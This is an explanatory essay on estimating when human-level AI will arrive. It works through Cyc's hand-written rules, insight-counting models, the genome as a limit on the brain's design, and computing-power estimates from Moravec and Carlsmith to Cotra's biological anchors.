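Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Expert systems were then at their most fashionable, but they were known to break down on problems their builders had not foreseen and to take a great deal of labour to build. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) traced both faults to a lack of general knowledge.

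Lenat and his colleagues argued that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge. Some of it is the sort found in an encyclopaedia. Some is common sense, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, which an encyclopaedia leaves out because every reader already knows it. People also draw analogies from subjects that seem unrelated to the problem. A doctor who is stuck might think of the treatment as a war and look for a way to contain the enemy. Lenat's team planned to spend about ten years entering enough of this knowledge for a computer to do the same.

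They expected the work to get easier as the system grew. Someone adding a fact to a nearly empty system has to write it from scratch, but in a large one they can copy a similar entry and change a few details. The computer might eventually do part of this itself. If it contained a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, and a statement that medicine is in some ways like warfare, it could prompt someone to write a medical version of the rule, with most of it already filled in.

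Accounts of Lenat's first estimate agree on the number of rules but differ on the labour. The IT History Society gives his 1986 estimate as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Others report at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Counts of the rules actually written also vary. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) gives 15 million rules, while a count for 2017 gives about 24 million rules and assertions. Lenat's team is unlikely to have added nine million in a year, so the two counts probably include different things. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), from Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the work, gives only "tens of millions". Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, gives the latest total of 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

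| | Lenat's estimate, 1986 | Outcome after about 40 years | Outcome ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 250,000 to 500,000 | 30 million | 60 to 120 |
| Person-years | 350 to 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 to 6 |

Lenat's estimate of the labour was reasonable by the standards of large software projects, and his highest estimate was about right. His team also entered rules 20 to 60 times as fast as he had planned, which is some evidence that copying and other aids helped, unless the later rules were smaller. Yet Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says it may never reach maturity. Failed projects usually run out of time or money before all their parts are built, but Cyc ended up with at least sixty times as many rules as Lenat first thought it needed. His main mistake was therefore overestimating how much ability a given number of rules would produce.

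Cyc can also serve as a rough test of Turing's estimate. Turing allowed for 3,000 person-years of work by sixty programmers, and Lenat's team wrote Cyc's thirty million rules by hand in about 2,000. Those rules exceed Turing's 10⁹ bits if they average more than 33 bits each, which is about four letters of ordinary text, so Cyc is almost certainly larger than the program he envisaged. Cyc cannot hold a conversation, which would not have surprised Turing, since it was not the program he had in mind. But it shows that knowing how large a program must be is of little use when nobody knows what should be in it.

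### Why the target moved

Part of the trouble was that ordinary sentences are more ambiguous than they seem. One of the first articles that Lenat's team tried to enter was about grebes, a family of water birds, and it said that grebes have small wings. The team found six things this could mean. For example, the wings might be short in absolute terms, shorter than one would expect of a water bird, or small for the bird's own body. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird. The other readings were needed for other facts, so the team defined six relations where they might have expected to need one. Each relation then needed its own entry specifying what kinds of things it applied to and how it was connected to the others.

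There is also no list of common-sense facts for a team to work through. Lenat (1995) points out, for example, that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. By then he was writing of a million more such assertions, already several times the original estimate. Nobody can look up how many of these facts an adult knows, because people don't notice that they know them until a machine gets one wrong. So the team could count the gaps it had filled without knowing how many remained.

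The most important reason is that Lenat never meant to write down everything by hand. Liu's essay, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), explains that Lenat expected the system to reach a point where it could learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. The figure of 250,000 was an estimate of how many rules it would need to reach that point.

Turing had described the same hope with a comparison to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that soon dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in this sense, so that one idea given to it would lead to more than one further idea. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each fact a system acquires leads it to learn r more facts without help. If r is below 1,

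total facts = facts entered by hand ÷ (1 − r)

The system ends up with twice what people typed in when r is 0.5, and ten times what they typed in when r is 0.9. At 1 or above, the growth no longer depends on the typing. Lenat was betting that r would rise as Cyc grew and would at some point pass 1. He had no measurements of r at different sizes to predict when, and he couldn't be sure that it would pass 1 at any size for a system of this kind. So when Cyc reached its first target and still could not teach itself, the failure could be explained equally well by a need for more rules or by rules being the wrong thing to add. Lenat kept to the first explanation, and according to Liu he repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

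Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider trading in which the system learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. Lenat wanted Cyc to make this sort of everyday inference, and the system could explain how it had done so. But for each new customer, staff still had to interview experts and go through documents before Cyc could start.

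There is room to dispute how much Cyc's failure proves. Cycorp argued in 2021 that machine learning finds correlations without causes, needs a lot of data and can't explain its results, and that a system of rules has none of these faults. Liu complains of the company's secrecy, which has given outsiders little chance to test what Cyc can do. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment but says he never managed to use it himself. Still, 2,000 person-years of work without a convincing public demonstration is good evidence that a count of rules doesn't measure the remaining distance. Cyc's failure doesn't prove that no system built on logic could have common sense.

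### McCarthy's Einsteins

If labour is the wrong unit, perhaps we should count discoveries. In 1977, John McCarthy, who named the field, was asked about the prospects for AI. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that it needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. He added that "you want the Einsteins first" and thought it would take five to 500 years. The remark has circulated in several forms; Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

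McCarthy meant the fractions as a joke, but the range of dates was a considered view. He had already given it in 1972, when he argued for continued government funding of AI research. He reasoned then that nobody had fully identified the main problems, and that the field clearly needed one stroke of genius and might need several. If one was enough, human-level AI might follow within a few years of it, but if many discoveries had to come one after another, the wait could be very long. The range covered any date from 1982 to 2477, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong. But McCarthy had a reason for making it so wide, while most of the narrower forecasts of the time gave no such reason for their dates.

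The order he gave matters too, because the Manhattan Project began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, and spending on that scale would have achieved very little in 1900. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, so 0.3 of it would be roughly $10 billion today, and AI companies spent more than that long ago. On McCarthy's account, then, how close we are depends almost entirely on how much of the 1.7 Einsteins' work is left.

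McCarthy's own view of the history gave little reason to expect the missing ideas soon. In *AI will be simple*, he points out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional logic, the study of how "and", "or" and "not" combine statements. George Boole worked that out 150 years later but missed predicate logic, which also deals with "all" and "some". These ideas look obvious once someone has explained them. McCarthy joked that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. However, only a handful of people worked on logic in those centuries, and many thousands now work on AI, so the gaps between discoveries should be shorter.

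### A model that counts insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, turned this way of thinking into an interactive model. The group listed and dated the main technical insights behind current AI, going back as far as China's Han dynasty. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets people get more out of the same resources, which excludes progress from buying more computing power. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model estimates how long it will take to find the rest.

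The simplest version assumes a constant rate of discovery, and one can work it out by hand. Suppose researchers have found N insights in T years, and that these are a share p of all the insights required. The total is then N ÷ p, which leaves N(1 − p) ÷ p to find. The rate so far has been N ÷ T a year, so

years left = T × (1 − p) ÷ p

N no longer appears in the formula, so the answer is the same whether the list has 20 entries or 2,000, and most of the work of compiling it has no effect. The dates can still show whether the rate has been constant, and they help the user choose T, which matters a good deal. If we started from the Han dynasty, a guess of 50% would put human-level AI about 2,000 years away. The table sets T at 70 years, from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2026. The last column drops the constant rate and assumes that the stock of insights doubles every 20 years, a figure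 chosen only for illustration.

| Guessed share already found | Years left at a constant rate | Year of completion | Years left if the stock doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 2306 | 46 |
| 50% | 70 | 2096 | 20 |
| 80% | 17.5 | about 2044 | 6 |

At a constant rate of discovery, raising the guess from 20% to 80% divides the remaining time by 16, whereas doubling the rate only halves it. Faster growth makes all the dates earlier, but the longest wait is still about seven times the shortest. Someone who guesses 50% is only saying that the field has as far to go as it has come. Nothing on the list helps the user choose a guess, because a historian can count only the insights that people have already had.

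We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a forecast what share of the necessary ideas had already been found. In 1977 the field was 21 years old. At a constant rate of discovery, five more years would mean that researchers had already found 81% of what they needed, and 500 more years would mean 4%. By giving that range, McCarthy was in effect saying that he had no idea what the share was.

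The model also treats all insights as equal and equally hard to find. If researchers tend to find the easy ones first, the rate will fall, and the dates in the table are too early. The dates could be too late if some of the insights already found turn out to be unnecessary, or if one discovery can replace several on the list. Some forecasters don't guess the share, and reason instead from how long people have tried without success. Others have tried to make the guess less arbitrary by listing what current systems can't do.

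### Lists of missing abilities

Such lists are as old as the field. Turing listed things that people of his day said a machine would never do, such as having initiative, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noted that people usually gave no argument for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were all built for narrow purposes. He also suggested that many of those machines' limitations came from their very small storage. Complaining that a machine's behaviour lacked variety, he said, was just a way of saying it didn't have much storage. This is an early form of the now common argument that a larger machine of the same kind might do what a small one can't.

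The current lists of what is missing come from people who know the systems well. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued through 2025 and 2026 that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents lacked several things, including the ability to keep learning, and that fixing these problems would take about a decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models don't form reliable models of the world, and that researchers will have to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a 2023 paper on what language models might learn from Cyc, he and Lenat listed 16 things that a trustworthy AI should have.

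These lists overlap, which gives them some weight, but they don't supply the number that the Median Group's model needs. The items are abilities, and one ability may need several new ideas or none. Karpathy said his estimate of a decade came from a general sense of the field, after some fifteen years of watching how its problems and predictions turned out. He didn't get it by adding up times for the separate items.

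Continual learning is a good example of the difficulty. A language model learns during training, and after that its parameters normally stay fixed. It can use whatever is in the conversation or in saved notes, but it doesn't get better at a job over six months the way a new employee does. Turing's child machine, by contrast, would have kept learning from its teacher.

Researchers disagree about what it would take to change this. A network that is trained further on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Some think the cure will be a training method that no one has found yet. Others expect that longer inputs and better notes will be enough for most jobs, or that developers can retrain their models often. If the first view is right, at least one insight is still missing, and perhaps several, whereas on the other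 two views there may be none, and what remains is engineering and cost. So people who agree about what today's systems fail to do can still disagree about how many ideas are missing.

Those who expect few new ideas to be needed can point to abilities that arrived without the insights once thought necessary. Cyc provides one of the clearest examples. Lenat argued in 1995 that facts like the one about peanut butter are unlikely to appear in textbooks, dictionaries or encyclopaedias, even those for children, because writers assume readers know them. This was a large part of the case for entering them by hand. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from ordinary text, apparently because the facts affect what people write even when nobody states them. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun similarly said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the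 table, and that no language model, however powerful, would learn this from text. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

This is evidence that people overestimate how many separate ideas are needed, and that an expert's feeling that something needs a new idea is not very reliable. But answering a question about a table is a much easier test than clearing the table, and LeCun still thinks that machines will have to learn about the physical world from video and other sensory data. The progress also didn't come from scale alone. The design of modern language models dates from 2017, and developers later added new kinds of training, first to make the models follow instructions and then to make them better at long chains of reasoning. The count of new ideas depends on whether these are classed as insights or routine engineering. Scale also seems more powerful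 than it is if we look only at its successes, because an ability that scale supplies soon drops off the critics' lists and becomes an example for people who credit scale. Continual learning was still on the lists in 2025, after several years in which the models had grown enormously.

In the Median Group's terms, an ability that arrives through scale reduces the number of insights required without adding to the number found. Suppose researchers had found 50 of 100 required insights, and larger computers then made 25 of the missing ones unnecessary. The share found would rise from 50% to 67% without any new discoveries, and at a constant rate the table's estimate of 70 years left would fall to 35.

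## The genome as an upper limit on the brain's design

Turing could not say how long the program for his child machine would have to be. We can use human children to put an upper limit on its length, because most of what evolution has built into a newborn's brain must have arrived in the child's DNA, and biologists know how much DNA there is. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has used this fact to argue that the brain's design is much simpler than it looks. In 2010 his argument started a bitter public dispute about what can be inferred from a genome.

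### From base pairs to bytes

The human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four possible pairs, which takes two bits to record, so the whole string comes to

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 million bytes

Before compression, the genome would roughly fit on a compact disc. Kurzweil then removes repetition, since some sequences occur hundreds of thousands of times. In *One Half an Argument*, an Edge essay replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 he had raised his estimate to 50 million. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports that he assigned about half of this to the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

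Kurzweil described the reduction to 50 million bytes as lossless compression, which would make the full genome recoverable from the short version. But the repeated sequences have mutated and no longer match exactly, and the best compression programs shorten a human genome by only about a fifth. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how much DNA is functional. The mathematician Warren Smith, in *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006), counted about 2% of human DNA as functional, or some 12 million bytes. Geneticists' later estimates, based on how much of the genome natural selection protects from change, are nearer 8%, or about 60 million bytes.

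A genome's total length is a loose limit on how complicated the design is. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person, but nobody thinks its design is 40 times as complicated.

### Too many connections to list

Even the full 775 million bytes could not hold a list of the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

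10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A small animal's genome has room for a wiring table. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The wiring is in fact nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

Neuroscientists have drawn two different conclusions from the mismatch. Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin argued in *Comments and General Discussion* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) that the brain must be many orders of magnitude simpler than a full map of its connections suggests, because nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak concluded in *Lost in translation* (2019) that most of the brain's detailed organisation must come from randomness and learning, and must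 therefore differ from one person to the next.

These views are compatible if we separate the design from any particular brain. Chance events during growth give each brain an enormous description length, just as random coin flips do for a string of bits, but nobody has to design those events. Nachev and colleagues mention a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's gut that produces the same rhythm in different animals, even though its individual settings differ between them. If many wirings can do the same job, a design only has to produce one of them.

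### Smith's six kilobytes

Smith got much lower figures than Kurzweil by measuring the chemistry that DNA sets up inside a cell instead of the DNA itself. Many different DNA sequences produce proteins that do the same thing, so a description of how the chemicals interact should be shorter than the sequence. Someone who knew the equations for these interactions and the contents of a fertilised egg could in principle calculate how the body and brain would grow.

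His smaller model has 33,000 chemicals, made up of one protein for each of 23,000 genes and 10,000 other substances. He assumed that each chemical is directly affected by two others on average, that 48 bits are enough to record the strengths of its interactions, and that 5 bits are enough for its starting concentration. The total is 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. The larger model also counts the segments that cells cut and splice when they read a gene. This gives 414,800 chemicals and 32.4 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. (Smith seems to have used natural logarithms where his formula needs base 2, but correcting this adds only about 14%.)

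He then divided both totals by 50, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar. This gave him final estimates of 6 and 81 kilobytes, each of which he thought was accurate to within a factor of four.

The estimates depend heavily on guesses about averages, although Smith found some support for them. He adapted a calculation by the computer scientist Eric Baum, based on an experiment in which about one in 10¹¹ random protein chains could bind to a particular molecule. If every useful function is about that common, 37 bits are enough to specify a protein by what it does. Doubling this to allow for regulation gives 1.7 million bits for a whole person, close to the total in Smith's smaller model. Smith admitted that this was "a rather dramatic extrapolation from one data point".

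The division by 50 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how hard human-level AI is. The resulting figure is the size of the change that separates people from an ape, so it is useful only to someone who already has an AI as capable as an ape. Smith acknowledged this and suggested that readers who preferred to start from another animal adjust the figure. Starting from a mouse would make it 5 to 15 times larger.

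| What the figure describes | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| List of all the connections in a brain | 460 terabytes |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome, 2010 | 50 megabytes |
| The part Kurzweil assigned to the brain | 25 megabytes |
| Smith's cell chemistry, before dividing by 50 | 300 kilobytes to 4 megabytes |
| Smith's difference between people and chimpanzees | 6 to 81 kilobytes |

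Smith also compared his results with the sizes of existing programs. One attempt at artificial intelligence, called Hayek, took up 75 kilobytes, which falls between his two estimates, and he thought this might mean that its designers were on the right track. But a program can easily be the right length and still be far from the right design. With another 14 kilobytes of code, Hayek failed to learn to solve Rubik's cube.

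### What Kurzweil claimed in 2010

The dispute began with Kurzweil's talk at the Singularity Summit. Ganapati reported for *Wired* that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away, and that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed with the estimate of a million lines.

The biologist PZ Myers's scathing *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* objected above all to the sentence "The design of the brain is in the genome". Myers wrote that the genome is a collection of molecular tools, and that a brain results from interactions between cells that biologists had barely begun to understand. Getting from the sequence to a brain would therefore require simulating all of development. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Nobody could have worked out what it does from its sequence, so researchers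 had to do experiments. He predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence by 2020. He was right, although by the end of that year the program AlphaFold had become very good at predicting proteins' shapes.

Kurzweil replied that the report had misrepresented him. He said he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, and that he had never proposed deriving a brain from its genome. The record supports him on both points. In an earlier essay for Edge, he had forecast adequate hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030, and said the software would come from studying the brain region by region. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code.

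The date made no difference to Myers (2010), who complained in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they would learn it. Without those figures, he argued, Kurzweil could not derive a date from "exponential" progress. This is a good criticism, and it applies to most of the estimates described so far.

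Myers was less convincing about information. He argued that a small seed can start a process in which later interactions add more and more information, so the size of the seed sets no limit. But interactions alone don't increase description length. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, and although someone reading the program wouldn't know the billionth digit, the digits contain no more information than the program. RHEB shows that it is hard to calculate what a sequence will do, not that interactions add information. The brain's design can exceed the limit only if information comes from outside the genome, and there are two obvious sources.

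### The cell that reads the DNA

One is the machinery that reads the DNA, since DNA in a test tube builds nothing. It needs a living cell, and the cell works as it does because of the laws of physics. A careful statement of the limit therefore has two terms:

description length of the innate design ≤ genome + decoder

The decoder is the shortest program that would make an ordinary computer do what the egg, the womb and the laws of physics do with DNA. Its length corresponds to the constant that appears when we measure description length on a different machine. If the genome contributes only 25 million bytes, a large decoder could make the limit meaningless.

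The decoder probably doesn't contain many bits of information. The physical laws governing atoms and molecules are short, and another human genome produced the womb. For the egg, Smith allowed 20 to 260 kilobytes to record the starting concentrations of its chemicals, although this omits where everything in the egg is. Brains develop successfully despite the constant random jostling of molecules in cells, so their design can hardly depend on the billionth digit of a physical constant, even though the later digits could in theory hold any amount of design information.

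But this program would have to simulate an embryo molecule by molecule for nine months, which is far beyond any computer. So the strict version of the limit applies to a program that nobody could run, and we need a further argument to show that a practical program could be as short.

*Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the dispute, offers one. It concedes that simulating a brain would probably take more than 50 million bytes, but maintains that matching the brain's abilities would not. Suppose that a fraction f of all the programs in some language can do a certain task. Picking one of them out takes about

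log₂(1 ÷ f) bits

DNA is an especially good language for tasks such as folding proteins and copying itself, because the molecules do these things physically. Intelligence is not a side effect of cell chemistry in the same way. Unless DNA also happens to be especially suited to encoding intelligence, programs that produce it should be about as common in computer code as in DNA, and should need no more bits.

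That seems a reasonable guess, but the post calls its conclusion "overwhelmingly probable", which is too strong when nobody has measured either fraction. Biology may well favour intelligence to some extent, since cells were exchanging signals and adjusting their behaviour long before brains existed. Computers have advantages too, such as exact arithmetic and perfect copying. We don't know which language is better suited to the job, or by how much.

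### What a child takes in

The other outside source is the environment. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella was right, so the limit applies to the rules by which a brain grows and learns, not to a brain at any particular age.

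How much this weakens the argument depends on whether engineers can easily supply what the environment supplies. Myers compared the genome to an Intel chip, whose transistors don't limit the size of the software that runs on it. He is right about the chip, but people had to write the software. Nobody has to design the light that falls on a baby's eyes, and a camera can record something similar for a machine. Speech and books are more like software, since people produced them with a lot of effort.

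Some abilities need very little of this input. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind. More often the genome provides a framework and experience fills it in. A young rat's brain starts to form a map the first time the rat explores outside the nest, but the contents of the map depend on where the rat goes.

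Kurzweil also cited repetition as evidence for a simple design. He said one module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement. Myers replied that the neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, all differ, and that the genome does not specify the differences. Novella similarly argued that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of connections. Myers and Novella may both be right, but if the differences are not in the genome, they must come from chance or experience. An engineer would then need to copy the process that produces the differences rather than each difference.

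Adults have also learned a great deal from other people. Smith estimated that a person retains about five bits a second from reading or listening. At that rate, it takes about 36 hours to acquire 81 kilobytes, and about 60 years, at 16 hours a day, to acquire as much information as the entire uncompressed genome contains. Smith agreed with Baum that culture supplies most of human intelligence, and applied his own figure to what allows people, but not chimpanzees, to have a culture. Kurzweil similarly said, according to Ganapati, that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

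The size of the genome limits the length of the program a child is born with, but this limit doesn't cover what the child learns later. In modern AI, the nearest counterpart to the genome is the short program that runs the training, not the parameters, which in Llama 3.1 take up about a thousand times as many bits as the human genome.

### Small codes for capable networks

If genomes can't list connections, they must hold rules for making them. Zador's example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which is enough to wire a grid of any size. Such a grid wouldn't do anything very interesting, though, and it is less obvious that a short set of rules could produce a network with a particular skill. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such rules could do so in artificial neural networks.

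They used a small network as the genome of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generated the whole large network. To find a good genome, the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, generated a new large network from it, and started again. They did this 500 times for the first task.

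The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a network that was 94% accurate before any training of its own. A genome with 1,038 times fewer parameters than the large network generated one that was 79% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the genome had encoded more than the general range of connection strengths.

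On photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller was 76% accurate before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect with genomes up to about 3,500 times smaller than their networks. A simulated running animal started well with a genome only 4.9 times smaller than its network. When Shuvaev and colleagues then made gravity 50% stronger, it adapted faster than an animal that started from an uncompressed network. The uncompressed networks had often learned odd tricks, such as sliding upside down, which they had to unlearn.

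The researchers had hoped that squeezing a network through a small genome would keep what was generally useful and drop the rest, but the results were mixed. A network built from a genome that encoded digit recognition learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. When the researchers moved a network from photographs to house numbers, its first layers transferred well, but its last two slowed learning. On their original task, compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved at the usual rate.

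These compressions also fall far short of what a human genome has to achieve. The largest was about 3,500-fold, while the list of the brain's connections is some 600,000 times the size of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a bigger network needs only slightly longer labels. A million times as many neurons would add about 20 binary digits to each, so much greater compression is possible in principle. They did not test a network on that scale, so their results don't show whether it would still perform well.

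Other methods have since produced related results. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reviews a variant of the technique that encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection, which is probably closer to how real brains develop. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes earlier work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities of connections between cell types. Their networks could control movement and do simple computations without learning. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks with internal loops performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, and their connections were far more compressible.

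*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) comes closer to biology by growing networks from a developmental genome. It reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. But the comparison included only 65 competent random networks and left out other compact ways of encoding a network, so the advantage may not come from growth itself. All of these networks are tiny next to a brain and do narrow tasks, so although they are good evidence that a short code can specify a skill, they are much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

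### The cost of finding the design

Finding each short code in the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues took a lot of computation, because the researchers had to keep training the large network to find the small one. They also used gradients, calculations that show which way to adjust each parameter, which evolution doesn't have. Zador attributes evolution's success to the experience of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

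The length of the genome doesn't measure how much search it took to find it. There are 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 50 million bytes, and *Complexity of Intelligence* ends with the joke that picking the right one should be easy. Smith estimated that at most 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ organisms have ever lived on Earth, not counting viruses. If each had been an independent random guess, they would have been enough to find one particular string of about 148 bits, or less than 19 bytes. Natural selection got much further because it could build on partial improvements.

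Kurzweil's argument still implies that if the innate part of human intelligence fits into tens of megabytes, people probably don't need to write trillions of lines of code. But we can't measure the remaining work by subtracting the length of today's programs from the length of the genome. The code that defines and trains a language model is already much shorter than 25 million bytes, so by that measure there would be nothing left to write.

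## Computing power: from the brain's speed to the biological anchors report

The code that trains a language model is short, but running it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Many forecasters have therefore supposed that AI mainly lacks computing power. The computing power a dollar buys has grown fairly steadily for decades, so a forecaster who knew how much human-level AI needs could extend the trend to predict when it will arrive.

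### Waiting for a computer as fast as the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time.

Ten years later he published a fuller version of the calculation. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because people understand its work better than that of most of the brain. It detects edges and movement in about a million small parts of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

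10⁶ parts × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Moravec now expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s, and in *Robot* (1999) he put robots with human-level intelligence at about 2040. His figure for the brain had risen only tenfold, which explains little of the delay. He had mainly changed his mind about which computers mattered. He thought nobody would use a scarce supercomputer to imitate one person when human intelligence was already plentiful.

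Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ a second

In 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed in 2023. A graphics card that sold for $1,600 in late 2022 does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, roughly 240 times too slow, although it is faster at the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. In 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. His average estimate was later, 2028, because he thought a long delay was possible.

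Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 2,000 times Moravec's first one, but if computers become a thousand times faster every decade, an error of a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by only ten years. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique of these forecasts written as a dialogue, gives this defence to an imaginary Moravec.

But supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator was more than three times as fast (Yudkowsky dates this to 2008). They passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013. Nobody knew how to make those machines do what a brain does, so either doing so required a much faster computer or speed was never the main obstacle.

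### Estimates of the brain's speed

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith published a study of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at less than 10%. He warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

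His main method was to count signals. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and on average a signal passes through each one between once every ten seconds and about once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effects of each signal, which gives

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, partly because neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's chemistry matters to the result.

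Carlsmith checked this in three other ways. The first was Moravec's method of finding a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scaling up to the whole brain. The second used the physical limit on erasing information. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This is close to a true upper limit, but it is so far above the other estimates that it hardly narrows them. The third considered how much information the parts of the brain can send one another, a method he thought nobody had developed very far.

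### Cotra's six anchors

A brain needs decades of learning before it can do a skilled job, and Moravec's calculation left this out. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, made this learning central to her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not the same as human-level AI, though she expected it to need a network of roughly human size.

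Nobody knows which natural process is the right comparison, so Cotra used six, which she called anchors. The cheapest is a human lifetime. She took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the brain's speed and multiplied it by a billion seconds, which is about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

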